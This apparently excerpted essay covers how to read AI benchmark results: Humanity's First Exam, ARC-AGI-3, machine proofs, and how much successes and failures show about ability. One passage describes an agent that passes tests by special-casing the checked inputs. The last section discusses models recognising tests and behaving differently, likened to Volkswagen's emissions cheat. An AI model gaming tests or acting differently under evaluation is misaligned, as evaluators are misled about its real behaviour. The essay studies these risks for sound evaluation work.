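By late 2026 the leading models could answer most easy questions, and some researchers were studying how consistently they did so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

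| Measure | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once within a family | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeats and variations | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The difference between the last two measures was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least.

Requiring several right answers in a row lowers any imperfect score, so a lower consistency score does not necessarily mean that the variations were harder than the originals. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Consistency scores still matter to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work. The best models got at least one answer right in every family, which suggests that they had each of the tested abilities to some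 degree, although a lucky guess is possible when the answer is a small number.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with picture problems than with text problems, probably because the models often failed to get the necessary details from the picture and so had nothing accurate to reason about.

These percentages are not typical of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also favoured failures that would look absurd. This is a sensible way to search for weaknesses, but it exaggerates how common they are.

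### Games without instructions

François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions.

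The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

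Scores depend on how quickly the player learns. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a limited bonus for beating the human. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December scores. The table shows scores in two setups. In the standard setup, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup uses a provider adapter that also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

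| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The same model does much better with the adapter, so many of its failures in the standard setup must have come from losing track of its earlier reasoning, not from an inability to work out the games.

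The leading models' scores come from 55 games that the Foundation keeps private. Scores on the 25 public games would mean little, because the Foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves. That program is a lookup table and would be useless on a game nobody had played for it. The private games also work differently from the public ones, so a high score on them is strong evidence that a model is not relying on memorised solutions.

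The people who write the software around a model can also contribute some of the ability. In the Foundation's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without special software and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a separate competition, using an open model on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then records in files which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. Because Frieder designed it for these games, its score reflects Frieder's understanding of them as well as the model's ability.

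A developer could also train a model on a huge number of similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although its instructions didn't explain the code. If GPT-6 Astra had similar practice with small games, its score would show that it can quickly learn new games of that kind, but not that it would adapt as quickly to an unfamiliar job.

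In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes Astra's use of compact symbols to write down the rules and current state of a game. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had argued for years that AI systems should do this. Such notes are some evidence of how the model succeeded, which a score alone does not provide. But Marcus considers it unknown how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

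### Proofs that nobody had written

Pfungst tested whether the horse Hans could add by asking questions whose answers nobody present knew. An open problem in mathematics also meets this condition, because nobody has solved it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

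The models cannot have retrieved this proof from their training data, because it did not yet exist. They may have taken many of the ideas from earlier papers, but human mathematicians do this too, and combining known ideas to solve a new problem is a good example of general competence. The proof is therefore much better evidence of such competence than a high score on an exam whose answers might have leaked.

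It is less informative about reliability. Suppose that a model's attempts at some problem succeed only once in a thousand times. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and a proof checker will pick out the successful attempt. If the same model gave equally unreliable answers on a subject where nobody could check them, it would be useless. To estimate how reliably a model proves theorems, one would also need to know how many problems it had tried and how many attempts it had made at each. (OpenAI's models may of course succeed far more often than this.)

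Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Such a proof would be evidence of what the two could do together. To judge Claude's competence alone, one would also have to know which ideas came from Alpöge.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that models which reason at length do well where their training data covers the subject and a program can determine exactly whether an answer is right, because developers can then train them on their successes. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. Advising a patient or negotiating a contract does not meet the second, since people may disagree about the right answer or learn it only years later. New proofs in several branches of mathematics are good evidence of a competence that extends across mathematics, but tests of advice are needed to show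 whether it extends to giving advice. The leading models of November 2026 still sometimes failed at the easy visual task of counting mugs.

### How to read a failure

When a model fails on slightly changed problems, people often argue that it lacks the ability being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor would be right to suspect that the student had memorised the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think people often apply it to language models too hastily.

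The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied the distinction between competence and performance to language models in 2024. They note that a model may have an ability and still fail because the task makes other demands, because the model runs out of computation, or because one mechanism inside it interferes with another. For example, having to write out a thousand moves in the Tower of Hanoi has little to do with understanding the puzzle.

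In the best-known example, language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks called tokens, so this word might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model processes each token as a single unit and has no direct access to the letters in it. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception, and argue that it is little evidence about the model's ability to reason or count.

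The explanation that models miscount letters because they read text as tokens is better than von Osten's excuse that his horse Hans did not respect ignorant questioners, because a tester can check it. If tokens are the problem, a model should count the letters correctly when someone types the word with a space between each letter. If it still miscounts, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Tomer Ullman altered a story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original story, she cannot see inside and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still failed to infer that she would know what was in it. The model seemed unable to keep track of what people believe. However, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when they stated explicitly that she could see the contents.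 In those cases, the model could apparently infer what she believed, but not that a transparent bag would let her see the popcorn. This failure is narrower than the one Ullman's result suggested, but it is still a failure, since most readers would not need the hint.

People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models make a similar mistake with the altered surgeon riddle, because the familiar story triggers the usual answer too quickly. They admit that people may be less easily fooled by that riddle.

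How much a failure should count against an ability depends on how often a system with the ability would fail in the same way. Suppose a system without the ability would fail a question 50% of the time. If a system with the ability would fail it only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds against the ability by 50/5 = 10. If an unrelated difficulty in the question raises that 5% to 40%, a failure multiplies the odds by only 50/40 = 1.25. Testers should therefore look for questions that are easy for anyone with the ability, and check whether they are easy by giving them to people.

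Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a model's method cannot be general because it differs from the human one. The small network that adds by combining angles on circles is a good example. It gets nearly every pair of numbers right, although people don't add that way.

Grzankowski and colleagues are right that isolated failures do not prove that an ability is absent, but their argument is weaker against a long series of failures. If a model fails after many different small changes, and its defenders need a new explanation each time, it becomes more likely that the model had only learned to handle the original problems. There is also no agreed rule about how much a problem must change. Replacing the names in a familiar story may leave it so close to the training data that success is weak evidence of the ability, while a new story may introduce difficulties that have nothing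 to do with the ability.

### Crediting an ability too soon

The opposite mistake is to credit a system with an ability after a few successes. Suppose a shallow rule gives the right answer to 90% of ordinary questions, while real understanding gives the right answer to every question, ordinary or altered. Ten right answers in a row to ordinary questions then multiply the odds in favour of understanding by only (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. One right answer to an altered question on which the rule works only 10% of the time multiplies them by 10.

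Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, discuss agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as programming or buying things online. They imagine two agents that each fix a fault in a program. One finds the cause and corrects it, while the other adds special instructions for the cases that the tests check. Both programs pass, but the second will fail on similar cases that the tests left out.

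Cherep and colleagues state the problem formally. Let M(A) be the score of an agent A, and φ(A) the property the tester cares about, such as its strategy. The score does not identify the property if there are two agents A and B with

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B).

One definition requires a behavioural test to be an additional measurement of what the agents do that gives different results whenever φ differs. This is a demanding requirement, because Moore's theorem implies that no finite record of behaviour can separate every pair of agents that would act differently in some situation. In practice, a test can separate only the strategies that the tester has thought of, or others that happen to produce different results.

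One way to tell an agent's strategies apart is to change its surroundings. Cherep and colleagues built software that alters a website's pages before a shopping agent sees them. They can change a product's price, its rating or a nudge towards buying it, and leave everything else the same. If the agent then chooses a different product, either the change or randomness in the agent's choices caused it. The leading agents they tested were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every kind of signal. Pfungst used a similar approach with the horse Hans.

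But a rigid system can also cope with some changes. Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison between learned controllers for walking robots and a very simple controller that moved the robots' legs in a fixed rhythm. Both did well on the usual tests. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working because it didn't use the sensors. A tester who tried only changes that the system should ignore would therefore rate the most rigid controller highest. Tests also need changes that call for a different response, such as an obstacle in the robot's path.

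### Systems that can recognise a test

All these tests depend on the assumption that the system handles test cases as it would similar cases in ordinary use. This assumption failed for Volkswagen cars whose software detected when they were undergoing an emissions test. The cars kept their emissions low during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

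A language model may also be able to recognise a test, since tests often have a distinctive format. Gemini 3 used the ARC-AGI colour code, which suggests that it had connected the grids with material from that test in its training data. This does not show that it behaved differently because it was being tested, but a model that can tell tests from ordinary requests could respond differently to them. Training could produce this difference without anyone intending it.

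There is a limit to how much difference this can make. Suppose that someone mixes equal numbers of test cases and cases from ordinary use, and the best possible judge can tell which is which with probability q. Let t be the system's failure rate in tests and u its failure rate in use. One possible judge runs the system on each case, guesses "use" if the system fails and "test" if it succeeds. This judge is right with probability

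½u + ½(1 − t) = ½ + ½(u − t).

The best judge must do at least as well, so u − t is at most 2q − 1. If the best judge is right 60% of the time, the failure rate in use could be up to 20 percentage points higher than in tests. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure would put the failure rate in tests below 1%, but the rate in use could still be as high as 21%. To keep the possible difference to one percentage point, the tester needs cases that the best judge can identify at most 50.5% of the time.

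A tester can try several judges, including the model itself, but a better one might exist. Drawing test cases at random from real requests helps if the system cannot tell from anything else in its surroundings that a case was selected for testing. For an agent, this means making the websites, files and replies in the test behave like real ones, which is much harder than copying a question.
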